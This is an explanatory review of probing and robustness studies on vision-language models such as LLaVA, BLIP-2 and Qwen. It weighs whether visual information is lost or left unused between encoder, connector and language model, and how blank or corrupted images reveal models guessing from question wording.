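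The order of the models fits this explanation. The drop in the written answers is 89% of the drop at the encoder probe for LLaVA-NEXT, 47% for LLaVA-1.5, 19% for InstructBLIP and zero for BLIP-2. This share is smaller for models whose answers were less accurate before the corruption, as in the earlier calculation with a language prior.

In a second experiment, the researchers made a change that should help. They took photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and replaced everything behind the main object with plain black or white. This raised the accuracy of the encoder and connector probes by about 11 to 12 points, but raised the accuracy of the two LLaVA models' answers by only 4 to 5. InstructBLIP's answers gained 1.0 point with a black background and lost 3.9 with a white one, although its output probe gained about 8 points in both cases. A stage that only resisted damage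 should still pass on an improvement, so this result supports the idea of poor transfer better than the corruption table does.

### Does poor transfer explain the smaller drops?

The results for the two BLIP models are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. BLIP-2 had no instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and Chandhok and colleagues think it may often fail to understand the question even when it has the visual information. It already gets 62% of the clean photographs wrong, so noise can't turn those answers from right to wrong.

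Corruption also changes the accuracy of BLIP-2's output probe much more than the average drop of 0.1 points suggests. The probe scores 57.6% on clean images. Its accuracy rises to 65.0% with snow and 65.5% with defocus blur, and falls to between 54% and 55% with the other five corruptions, so the gains and losses nearly cancel in the average. The researchers don't explain the gains, but a change of about 8 points shows that the output features clearly still depend on the image.

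The InstructBLIP results are inconsistent with the explanation at one stage. If the corruption's effects faded in the language model, the output probe should lose less than the encoder probe, but it loses more (4.5 points against 2.7). The loss shrinks only in the written answers, which already omitted much of the information recoverable by the output probe.

In LLaVA-NEXT, the difference between the encoder probe and the answers is 0.8 points. The Pascal VOC test set has 2,100 photographs, so the sampling error for a single accuracy near 90% is about 0.7 points. With Gaussian noise, the most damaging corruption for this model, accuracy falls by 11.8 points in the encoder probe and 11.1 points in the answers, so nearly all of the loss measured at the encoder also appears in the answers.

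That leaves LLaVA-1.5, whose answers start at 90.2% accuracy and so have room to fall. Their accuracy drops less than half as much as the encoder probe's. The difference remains after subtracting the 6.7% expected from guessing, with the answers keeping 97% of their advantage over chance and the encoder probe keeping 93%. Poor transfer could explain this, but so could real robustness. The language model receives all 576 visual tokens separately and can rely on those the noise damaged least, whereas the pooled probe averages good patches with bad ones.

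The researchers also conclude that the connector is the least robust point and that a Q-Former is more stable than LLaVA's MLP. The drops at the connector are 2.7 and 3.6 points for the BLIP models and 6.5 and 8.4 for LLaVA, but most of that difference is already there at the encoder, and the two families use different encoders. The connector adds 0.8 points to the drop in BLIP-2, nothing in InstructBLIP, 0.5 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8 in LLaVA-NEXT. These additions are too small and too similar to show that either design is more stable.

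All the corruption results come from Pascal VOC, which is an easy task for both LLaVA models. Identifying dog breeds would be a better test, because the encoder probe scores about 70 points higher on it than LLaVA-1.5's answers do. If poor transfer hides damage, corruption should lower the probe's accuracy but barely change the answers.

This damping doesn't always occur. Chandhok and colleagues also blacked out the object while keeping its outline and background. LLaVA-NEXT's encoder probe score fell by 13.8 points and its answer score by 26.4, while InstructBLIP's fell by 8.2 and 18.3. The answer scores fell about twice as much as the probe scores, perhaps because a probe trained on ordinary photographs can still use the background. Whatever the cause, the answers depended heavily on the object's appearance, so these models can't be ignoring the picture altogether.

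### Comparing a probe with a language model

Part of the trouble is that the comparison is between a probe that has just been trained on the task and a model that hasn't, though both use the same features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, measured how much such training can matter. They replaced the encoders of four vision-language models with a shared one, DINOv3, and trained a small network, the readout, to translate its features for each frozen language model. They also trained a module to undo the effect of corruption on the features. They then held the repaired features fixed and trained only the readout further, which improved scores in 33 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

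Many of the gains were modest. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 58.82 to 59.67, while extra training on clean images alone brought it to 59.35. On the counting benchmark TallyQA, the same model gained 5.7 points. A better-trained reader can therefore score higher on identical features, and training may account for some of the gap between a probe and an untrained answer. Training alone can't explain the 66-point fall from the encoder probe to the output probe on dog breeds, because both probes are trained. Zhu and colleagues note that their comparison can't distinguish lost information from a mismatch between features and reader.

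A mismatch between a probe's training and test images matters especially for corruption. Suppose a probe predicts the colour of bananas from one feature, which is +1 for yellow and −1 for green, with its boundary at zero. Snow adds 1.5 to the feature in every photograph. Yellow bananas are now at 2.5 and green ones at 0.5, so the probe classifies them all as yellow, and its accuracy falls to 50% if the colours are equally common. The feature still holds the same information about colour, because the two groups are as far apart as before. Retraining the probe on snowy images, or subtracting 1.5 from the feature, would restore its accuracy.

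*Response Wide Shut?* doesn't specify whether the researchers retrained the probes on corrupted images. If they did, the drops measure how much less information a linear probe can extract. Otherwise, the drops also include the effect of training the probes on clean images and testing them on corrupted ones, and the encoder may have kept more information than the table suggests.

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, show that mismatch can account for most of a probe's loss. They tested three small recent models, among them Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 765 questions about real-world scenes, with 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Their correction shifts and rescales each feature so that its mean and spread match those of clean images:

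T(x) = μ_clean + (σ_clean / σ_corrupt) · (x − μ_corrupt)

Here μ is the mean of a feature over many images and σ is its standard deviation. The correction is the same for every image, so it can't restore details that corruption erased from a particular image. It recovered most of what a linear probe had lost when applied to the connector's pooled output, but it helped the models' answers much less. Corruption had lowered their accuracy by 8 to 12 points, and the better of two versions of the correction, applied inside the encoder, recovered between 9% and 15% of that loss.

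Average pooling explains the contrast. Piórczyński and colleagues found that a corruption moves each visual token in its own direction, and only a small part of the movement is common to all tokens and images. Averaging cancels much of the individual movement and leaves the common part. If 576 tokens moved independently, the mean would show only about 1/24 of a typical token's movement, but all of any shared shift. A pooled probe is therefore exposed mainly to damage that one simple correction can undo, while the language model receives the damage to individual tokens. The difference between the two drops therefore doesn't measure how much damage failed to get through.

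### When the answer beats the probe

On the spatial task, the model's written answers are more accurate than the encoder probe, which reverses the usual order. The images are synthetic scenes, and the model has to say whether one object is to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe scores 50.2%, and its written answers score 63.0%. With a 13-billion-parameter language model, the answers reach 74.0%, while the encoder probe stays about the same at 50.5%.

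In LLaVA-1.5 the picture can influence the answer only through the encoder. Vicuna scores 25.6% without the picture, which is close to chance, so the wording of the questions reveals almost nothing about the answers. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to support at least 74% accuracy. The probe reached only 50%, but a probe's score is a lower bound on the information available in the features.

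Chandhok and colleagues conclude instead that the encoder loses the spatial information and the language model makes up for some of the loss. They point out that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a dataset used to train CLIP-type encoders, describe spatial arrangement, compared with about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on such data can teach the language model to read positions from the visual tokens, but it can't supply a dog's position in a new picture if the tokens don't contain it.

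The design of the probe may explain its low score. Average pooling discards the order of the patches, and the encoder probe never receives the question. A picture of a dog to the left of a cat can be correctly labeled "left" or "right", depending on which animal the question is about. A probe that could tell "side by side" from "one above the other", but didn't know which object the question was about, would score 50%. The encoder probes of all the models in the study score between 47% and 51%. Chandhok and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it could be tested by giving the probe the names of the two objects in order.

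Conversely, the model may not use the information that a successful probe finds. The dog-breed results already suggest how much what a probe finds can differ from what the model uses.

### Probes that look for the corruption

The probes described so far are trained to predict the right answer to the question. A researcher can also train a probe to predict whether the image was corrupted, or how. Together with a probe for the colour of the bananas, this can help show whether the earlier stages removed only the speckle or the colour as well.

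*Visual data-type understanding does not emerge from scaling vision-language models* (Udandarao, Burg and colleagues, 2023), one of the earlier studies, tested 39 models directly on pictures of animals in 27 "data types", including noise, blur, snow, rotation, cartoons and tattoos. The models had to choose the description that matched each picture's data type. They were scored on informedness, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 1. The best CLIP-like model scored 0.47 on the synthetic pictures, and the best model with a full language model scored 0.22. The models averaged 0.89 on naming the animal.

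The researchers then examined the features of one version of CLIP. A classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours scored at least 0.94 for the animal but between 0.29 and 0.40 for the data type. A linear probe scored 0.99 for the animal and 0.84 for the data type. Nearest neighbours depend on the whole feature vector, in which differences between animals dominate, whereas a linear probe can pick out a weak signal and ignore the rest. But the probe was scored on the same images it was trained on. With 1,350 images and 1,024 features, a linear classifier could fit even random labels well, and Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. They conclude that CLIP is "somewhat invariant" to data types.

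Later results on separate test images suggest the opposite. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of 47 encoders. They processed each training image with a randomly chosen setting, such as one of six levels of JPEG compression, and tested whether the classifiers could identify the setting on new images. The classifiers did best with encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP. For some of these encoders, accuracy exceeded 80% for compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. *Substance or Style* (2023), a Google Research study, had likewise found that probes could identify dozens of transformations from six types of image features.

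The two conclusions about CLIP conflict less than they seem to. Traces of the processing take up little of the feature space compared with the animal, but a simple classifier can still find them. Ramos and colleagues found that an image's nearest neighbours tend to share its processing as well as its content, which can mislead a classifier that relies on similarity. They suggest that CLIP-type encoders keep these traces because their training doesn't include strong artificial alterations of the images. When a vision-language model's answers are stable under mild compression, its encoder has often still kept some trace of the compression.

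*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) compared the accuracy of such a probe with how often the models' answers changed. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and selected 83 images for which this barely changed the output of one model, Qwen3-VL. Zhang then trained a probe on each of six models' encoders to distinguish the blurred images from the originals, keeping both versions of an image in either the training set or the test set. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' most likely answer changed for only 2% to 11% of the same images.

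So the probe could detect the blur in the encoder's output, but the blur usually didn't change the answer. Zhang summarises this as a gap of 0.66 to 0.71, the probe's accuracy minus the share of answers that changed. This gap overstates the contrast, because a probe that had learned nothing would still be right 50% of the time. If 5% of answers changed, that probe would produce a gap of 0.45. Qwen3-VL's low rate of changed answers is also unsurprising, because the images were chosen so that its output hardly changed. The other five models are better evidence, because their outputs weren't used to choose the images.

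Even for those five, an unchanged answer isn't necessarily a fault. If the question is whether there is a spoon in the picture and the blurred spoon is still recognisable, "yes" remains correct. The probe shows that the encoder registered the blur, but whether the answer should have changed depends on what the blur removed. Zhang also probed only the last layer of each encoder, so the experiment doesn't show whether the blur was still detectable in the visual tokens the language model received.

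*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) moves the probe to the connector's output and uses it to separate two groups of images on which an adversarial attack ended differently. The probe scored 0.86 on the attacked images and 0.63 on clean versions of them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The attack's outcome therefore seems partly predictable before the language model starts its answer. But the researchers defined the two groups by a measure of loss computed from the same features the probe received. They warn that the probe may partly be recovering that definition, and they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

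## Is visual information destroyed on the way to the answer, or left unused?

Some visual information is certainly lost. Scaling a large photograph down before encoding can erase the print on a fruit sticker, and no later stage can restore it. For the later stages (the encoder, the connector and the language model), researchers have much better evidence that information survives but goes unused than that it is destroyed.

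A successful probe proves that a detail is present, but a failed one doesn't prove it is gone. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probes 14 frozen encoders. When a probe scores about as well as probes trained on shuffled answers, the paper therefore concludes only that the probe recovered little from the averaged features.

### Image pairs that CLIP barely separates

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) makes the best-known case against the encoder. Tong, Liu and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs that look different to people but nearly the same to CLIP. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. For each of these "CLIP-blind pairs", they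 wrote a question about the visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Their benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs, and a model earns credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

Guessing between two options for each of two images gets both right 25% of the time. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people, who answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP scored below 25%. A model can score below the guessing rate by giving the same answer for both images, because that answer is wrong for one of them when the correct answers differ. These scores are three years old and are weak evidence about current models.

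Tong and colleagues give two reasons for attributing the errors to CLIP. First, they sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting, and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the patterns where CLIP did badly. The correlations were above 0.7, but each was computed from only nine points. Second, mixing DINOv2's features into LLaVA improved its MMVP score, although the model followed instructions noticeably worse once DINOv2 supplied more than three quarters of the mixture. Larger CLIP-type models helped with only two of the nine patterns.

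But nearly identical vectors can differ in a way that is easy to detect. Suppose CLIP represents a dog facing left as (10, 1) and a dog facing right as (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, so they would qualify as a blind pair, yet the sign of the second number gives the direction. A high similarity therefore shows that the difference is small compared with what the images share, not that it is missing.

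Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested CLIP, which normally answers by comparing an image with candidate captions, against models that feed the same encoder's output to a language model and generate text. The generative models did better, especially on spatial reasoning, where CLIP was close to chance. The encoder had therefore recorded the positions of objects, but CLIP's method of comparison did not use them. A low CLIP score is thus weak evidence that the encoder lost information. The MMVP failures could come from details that CLIP never recorded, details that are hard to read in its features, or both.

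### What changes at the connector

Li and colleagues, whose formula for the path from image to answer appeared earlier, devised two measures of what the connector does to the encoder's output. The first is the neighbour-overlap ratio. For an image x, they list its k most similar images in a collection, once by the encoder's output and once by the connector's, and count how many appear in both lists:

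R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

A ratio of 1 means the connector kept all the same neighbours. LLaVA had the highest average, 61.6%, across three image collections and lists of 10, 50 and 100 neighbours. Idefics2 kept around 50% of its neighbours, and Qwen2.5-VL kept just over 10%.

A reversible operation, which loses no information, can also produce these numbers. For example, if image A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2), then B is A's nearest neighbour. A connector that triples the first coordinate moves B to (3, 0) and makes C the nearest. The overlap for A at k = 1 is then zero, although dividing the first coordinate by three would restore the original positions.

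Li and colleagues also tested whether the new neighbours were worse. They used each photograph in a collection covering 200 bird species to search for others of the same species, both before and after the connector.

| Model | Neighbour overlap on bird photographs | Correct first result, before connector | Correct first result, after connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 13.1% | 10.9% |
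| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 4.2% | 10.7% |

Retrieval became worse in the two models that kept more neighbours and much better in Qwen2.5-VL, which kept almost none. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-VL improved because its developers continued to train its encoder together with the rest of the model, so that the connector's output groups images by meaning more than the encoder's output does. By the data processing inequality, the connector can't have added information about the birds, but it made the species easier to find by distance. The overlap ratio measures how much the arrangement of images changed, and the bird results show that such a change can help or hurt retrieval.

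The second measure looks at individual patches. The researchers train a separate network f to recover the encoder's vector for each patch (i, j) from the connector's output, and record the squared error:

loss(x, i, j) = ‖ψ(x)ᵢⱼ − f(CONN(ψ(x)))ᵢⱼ‖²

On COCO photographs the average loss was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Because the researchers standardised the features beforehand, a network that always output the mean vector would score about 1 if the reported loss is an average over single numbers. In that case, roughly 91% of the variation in the encoder's features can be recovered from LLaVA's visual tokens, and none from Qwen2.5-VL's. The Qwen2.5-VL result is implausible as a measure of lost information, because that model's tokens sort birds by species better than the encoder's features do.

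A check on LLaVA suggests that the reconstruction network accounts for part of the measured loss. When Li and colleagues replaced LLaVA's simple reconstruction network with a transformer, the loss on one set of photographs rose from 0.050 to 0.237, although the visual tokens were the same. They measured Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL with transformers, so the ranking of the three models is unreliable. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether a loss comes from the connector or from what the reconstruction network failed to learn. A low loss, like LLaVA's, is more informative because it shows that most of the encoder's output is still recoverable.

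Comparisons within one model avoid part of this problem. VizWiz is a set of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, with the region containing the answer marked. In LLaVA, higher loss inside that region went with lower accuracy, while higher loss elsewhere went with higher accuracy. For one photograph, the question was "What is the fifth number?" The patches showing the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten worst reconstructed in the image, and LLaVA answered "18". For Idefics2, higher loss anywhere in the image went with lower accuracy, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. The LLaVA result is the best sign that a connector sometimes loses information needed to answer a question. But it is only a correlation, and small or cluttered text may be hard both to reconstruct and to read.

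### Readable features and near-chance answers

Early evidence about the language model came from very simple pictures. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), models often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped. Linear probes could extract the answer both before and after the connector, so the language model was receiving the information it needed.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison across six tasks, using four models that share a language model, Vicuna, but have different vision encoders. The developers had trained only the connector, so each encoder was identical to its standalone version. One task, low-level matching, uses two photographs of the same scene, taken in different light or from different angles. One photograph has a single dot and the other has four lettered dots, and the vision-language model has to name the letter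 that marks the same point. The direct readout takes the encoder's feature vector at each dot and picks the letter whose vector is most similar to the single dot's, without any training.

Semantic correspondence works the same way, but the matching parts belong to different objects, such as the left legs of two animals. In object affordance, the matching parts serve the same purpose, such as handles. The other tasks are to identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings shares a third one's style, and which of three or four pictures shows a different object. Only the depth task needed a trained readout. The table gives the results for the model with DINOv2.

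| Task | Chance | Direct readout of encoder | Model's answer | Model's answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Object affordance | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Depth order | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd object out | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

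The readout also outperformed the vision-language model on every task with the other three encoders. Averaged over all four encoders, the gap ranges from 15 points for semantic correspondence to 45 for low-level matching. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks but never produced the best vision-language model, so ranking encoders by the performance of the models built on them can give the wrong order.

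The readout has an easier task than the model because the researchers find the dots and choose the rule for comparing them. The model has to locate the letters in several pictures joined into one low-resolution image and interpret the question. Joining the pictures probably explains only part of the gap. On the odd-object task, Fu and colleagues also tested three models that accept separate images. LLaVA-NEXT and Phi-3 scored near chance, and Qwen-VL reached 43%, well below DINOv2's readout.

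To find where the information went, the researchers applied the same readouts to the visual tokens after the connector and after each layer of the language model. The readouts generally worked about as well there as on the encoder's output. The main exceptions were sharp drops in the DINOv2 model's accuracy on object affordance and art style in the last layer. A last-layer drop may also help explain why Chandhok and colleagues found so little information about dog breeds when they probed the language model's final features.

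To test whether better instructions would help, Fu and colleagues put up to ten trainable vectors in front of the question and optimised them on 1,000 examples of the task. The gains were small and soon levelled off. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks. On the matching tasks, it also shifted the model's attention towards the reference point and the lettered options.

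Fine-tuning also changed which letters the models favoured. For low-level matching, the total variation distance between the distributions of chosen and correct letters fell from 0.49 to 0.12 when the researchers tuned the language model. It was 0.36 when they tuned the connector and 0.50 when they tuned the encoder. A model that chose letters at random in the right proportions would also score close to zero, so this distance doesn't measure accuracy. To the extent that the gains from tuning the language model go beyond better-balanced guessing, the visual tokens must already have contained the needed information, because this tuning can't add anything to them.

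Recent studies have found the same gap on other tasks. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) asked models to judge the slant of a textured surface. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a linear probe explains at least 99.2% of the variation in slant from the first transformer layer of the encoder onwards, and the paper places the bottleneck where vision meets language. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that the gap arises because these models convert what they see into words and then work with those. They do much better on things that have names than on things that don't, although probes find enough information about both. Teaching a model invented names for new shapes closed much of the gap, and training it directly on the matching task worked better still.

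### How the language model changes visual features

Fu and colleagues compared features with answers over whole sets of questions. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) also compared them question by question in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. They studied the key and value vectors that the language model stores for each visual token at every layer. The key determines how strongly later words attend to the token, and the value is what those words receive from it. The image usually comes before the question, and each token receives information only from earlier ones, so both vectors depend on the image alone.

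In LLaVA-OneVision, the best of these values outperformed the connector's output on all six tasks tested. On semantic correspondence, for example, the score rose from 36.9 to 46.1. The language model receives the photograph only through the connector, so the rise means that the model's layers made the information easier to use. Selection also contributed to the rise, because the researchers report the best result from all layers and attention heads. For tasks that involve outlining objects, performance peaked at layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply.

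The same experiments suggest that multimodal training can make an encoder's features less usable. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder is a further-trained version of SigLIP. The original SigLIP did better than the connector's output on all six tasks, and better than the best values inside the language model on three. The comparison doesn't show whether the decline came from the extra training or from the connector.

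Liu and colleagues then report that on 33.3% of art-style questions, the image values gave the correct answer and the model gave the wrong one. This figure needs to be compared with a guessing baseline, because the task has two options and blind guesses would be right on half of the questions the model got wrong. The image values' accuracy and the guessing baseline in the table are calculated from the published figures.

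| Task | Model's answer correct | Image values correct | Values correct, answer wrong | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| Visual similarity | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| Semantic correspondence | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% | 16.0% |

On art style and visual similarity, the image values contain usable information that doesn't reach the answer. On semantic correspondence, answers read from the values were correct less often than chance on the questions the model had failed. The values and the model tend to fail on the same questions, so this task gives little sign of unused information.

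Changing how a model attends to the image can recover some of the visual information it leaves unused. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026), the deeper layers of several models attended to the correct region of the image even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting that region raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training. Liu and colleagues instead blocked keys that were nearly the same for every image. Doing this in the last ten layers raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 78.1 to 81.2 on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture.

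The language model can also repair weak features. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognise parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They used the features of each image patch to rank the language model's vocabulary and checked how high the correct word ranked. They then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image, so that the model had to identify an ear without its patches attending to the rest of the cat.

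Blocking attention in the language model alone made little difference, because the encoder had already combined the ear with its surroundings. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made performance collapse. But when the researchers blocked it only in the encoder, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters recovered most of the lost performance, and the correct word rose in the ranking at later layers than usual. The language model combined the ear with the rest of the cat, which was still available in the other visual tokens, rather than creating information about the picture.

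The repair depended on the model's size and on how many layers were blocked. When the researchers blocked attention in only the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered fully, but smaller models did not. Blocking the last 18 layers, which left only the first six intact, did nearly as much lasting damage as blocking all 24. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers extract something the language model can't replace, but this comparison suggests that the middle layers do.

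This kind of repair could make a model's answers stable for a good reason. If speckle ruins the patches showing a banana's tip, the language model may still identify it from the rest of the fruit. Takishita and colleagues blocked attention rather than corrupting the images, so they show that such a mechanism exists but not how much it contributes on noisy photographs.

### Can a hidden perturbation affect later answers?

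If an early stage turns a clean photograph and its speckled copy into exactly the same features, neither asking the language model a new question nor training it further can make its answer depend on the speckle. This follows from the model's structure, so it needs no experiment. It holds only if the earlier stages stay fixed. Retraining the encoder or giving the Q-Former a different question may let the speckle through.

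A perturbation that reaches the language model without changing the answer can still affect answers after the language model is fine-tuned. Suppose a model ignores the sticker on a fruit and guesses among four brands. It scores 25% on both clean and speckled photographs, so its accuracy drop is zero. A company then fine-tunes the language model to read stickers, and accuracy rises to 80% on clean photographs and 55% on speckled ones. The drop is now 25 points, although the encoder and connector are unchanged. The model is more accurate on both kinds of photograph, but its earlier drop of zero did not predict how speckle would affect it after fine-tuning.

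Experiments support only part of this example. Fu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning the language model can bring unused visual information into the answers, but they used only unperturbed images. Zhang's blur experiment, described earlier, showed that traces of a perturbation can remain in the encoder's output while most answers stay the same. Together, these results suggest that fine-tuning would make such traces affect the answers, but neither experiment tested this. A direct test would freeze the encoder and connector, fine-tune the language model on clean images, and compare the accuracy drop under the same corruption before and after fine-tuning.

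The evidence for a new prompt is weaker. Fu and colleagues gained little from optimising the prompt. When Liu and colleagues placed a short description before the image so that it could influence the visual features, the score for labelling regions of night-time highway scenes rose from 63.4 to 68.2. A description of the wrong kind of scene lowered it to 62.1. On two other tasks, the correct description added at most half a point. A prompt can therefore change how usable visual information is, but these experiments don't show that it can make a previously harmless perturbation change an answer.

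Random speckle moves the features in directions that may not affect the answer, whereas someone designing a targeted attack searches for directions that do. Even if an early stage removes speckle completely, it may pass on a change designed to survive it, so a test with speckle doesn't show that the stage would stop an attack. For example, averaging neighbouring pixels shrinks random noise, but if all the pixels become slightly brighter together, the average brightens by the full amount.

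## How much apparent robustness comes from ignoring an input?

A blank image is the most extreme form of image corruption. If a model answers a question correctly from a blank image, it can also answer that question under blur, snow or speckle without using the image. Accuracy on blank images is therefore a rough estimate of how much of a robustness score could come from the wording of the questions and from luck. Published estimates range from about a tenth of the score on clean images to more than half.

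### Answers to a blank picture

Chen and colleagues included a plain white image among the 20 image corruptions in their 2023 benchmark. Their base model joined one of CLIP's encoders to a small language model, and they adapted it in 11 ways to four tasks. VQAv2 and GQA involve answering questions about photographs, NLVR2 involves judging whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, and the fourth task is captioning COCO photographs. On white images, the models kept more than half of their score on clean images in each of the first three tasks. They kept the least on captioning, where there is no question or statement to guess from.

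On NLVR2, a model could keep "more than half" of its clean score by guessing. The version with every parameter retrained scored 73.0% on clean images. Random guessing on true-or-false questions scores 50% on average, which is 68% of that score.

Guessing also inflates the results for ordinary corruptions. Averaged over the image corruptions at their highest severity, the same version kept 90% of its accuracy on NLVR2 but only 68% of its captioning score. Its NLVR2 accuracy fell from 73.0% to 66%, or from 23 points above chance to 16. It therefore kept 69% of its margin above chance, about the same as for captioning. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because captions are graded by their similarity to human ones, but guessing could account for most of the apparent difference.

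*Seeing without Looking* (2026) repeats the test on newer open models and also tries other ways of removing visual information, such as randomly dropping up to three quarters of the visual tokens. In one experiment, the models answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" to 300 of POPE's questions about whether an object is present. In the heavy-noise condition below, the image is one quarter photograph and three quarters random noise.

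| Model | Original | Top half black | All black | Heavy noise | "Unknown" under heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.0% | 88.3% | 50.3% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 86.3% | 50.3% | 69.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.3% | 85.3% | 50.3% | 15.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 50.0% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

Given a black picture, LLaVA and both Qwen models answered "no" to every question. "No" is correct for 151 of the 300 questions, so they kept 52% to 54% of their clean accuracy. "No" is also arguably the right answer when the question is whether a black picture contains a dog. A black picture still has content, so this test differs from withholding the image.

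The tendency to say "no" also hides part of the drop in accuracy when only some of the picture is missing. Blacking out the top half lowered LLaVA's overall accuracy by 5.7 points. Its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.9% on questions whose correct answer was "yes" but rose from 96.0% to 98.7% on the others.

Under heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma answered "unknown" about four times in five, which the scoring counts as wrong. When Qwen3-VL-32B gave any other answer, it was right 79% of the time. The smaller Qwen model never answered "unknown" and scored 69.7%, so by accuracy it appears far more robust than Qwen3-VL-32B.

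The rest of the picture can also support an answer. For example, a kitchen with a black patch on the table still suggests a bowl. On the "yes" questions, blacking out only the object's pixels lowered the mean probability of "yes" from 0.93 to 0.77, and blacking out the whole rectangle around the object lowered it to 0.61.

When the models had to describe the picture freely, they had much less to rely on besides the picture itself. LLaVA's descriptions mentioned 49% of the objects in the original photographs and 44% after strong blur, but only 6% when the picture was black. Nearly half of the objects it mentioned for black pictures were invented. This agrees with the 2023 result for captioning.

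Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) give the lowest estimate in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* They took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, kept each image's original question, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder ones. For the hardest set, they gave Gemini only the image, not the original question. The study's percentages are shares of replies that another language model, Qwen3-14B, judged equivalent to the reference answer, so they measure accuracy rather than reliance on a prior.

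Eleven models scored between 40% and 74% on the original questions and between 10% and 42% on the hardest set. Some figures for the stronger models are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 31.6% overall on the hardest set, but its category scores average about 48%.

Singla and colleagues also asked six open models the same questions without an image. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, so the models kept only 10–15% of their clean scores. Part of the contrast with POPE and NLVR2 probably comes from the form of the answers, because a blind guess at a number or a name is rarely right. Another part may come from models replying that they can't see a picture, which the judge would mark wrong even if the model could have guessed well when pressed.

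The researchers take their results as evidence that models rely on text. The test without images shows that the correct answers mostly depended on the picture, but it doesn't show that the wrong answers came from a prior. Models may get the hardest questions wrong simply because those questions are difficult. Human reviewers corrected 43% of Gemini's own reference answers to them, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three sets.

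A model that scores near zero without the image may still fall back on its prior when a photograph is blurred, even if it reads clear photographs properly. Blank pictures can't reveal this, because they contain no visual information to compete with the prior.

### When the picture contradicts the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied this competition between the picture and the model's prior in eleven open models. Most of their results come from WHOOPS, a set of images that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. The model has to complete a statement about the picture, and without seeing the pirate it would say "parrot". For each model, the researchers kept only the images for which it preferred the expected answer without the picture, which left about 400. When the models saw clear versions of these images, they gave the answer that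 the picture supported between 64% and 82% of the time, and the expected answer otherwise.

They then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted this formula for each model:

logit P(image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c

"Image wins" means the model prefers the answer supported by the picture, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The clarity τ is 1 for an undamaged image and 1/(1 + σ²) after a blur of width σ. The prior π is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without the picture. The weights a and b set how much clarity and the prior matter.

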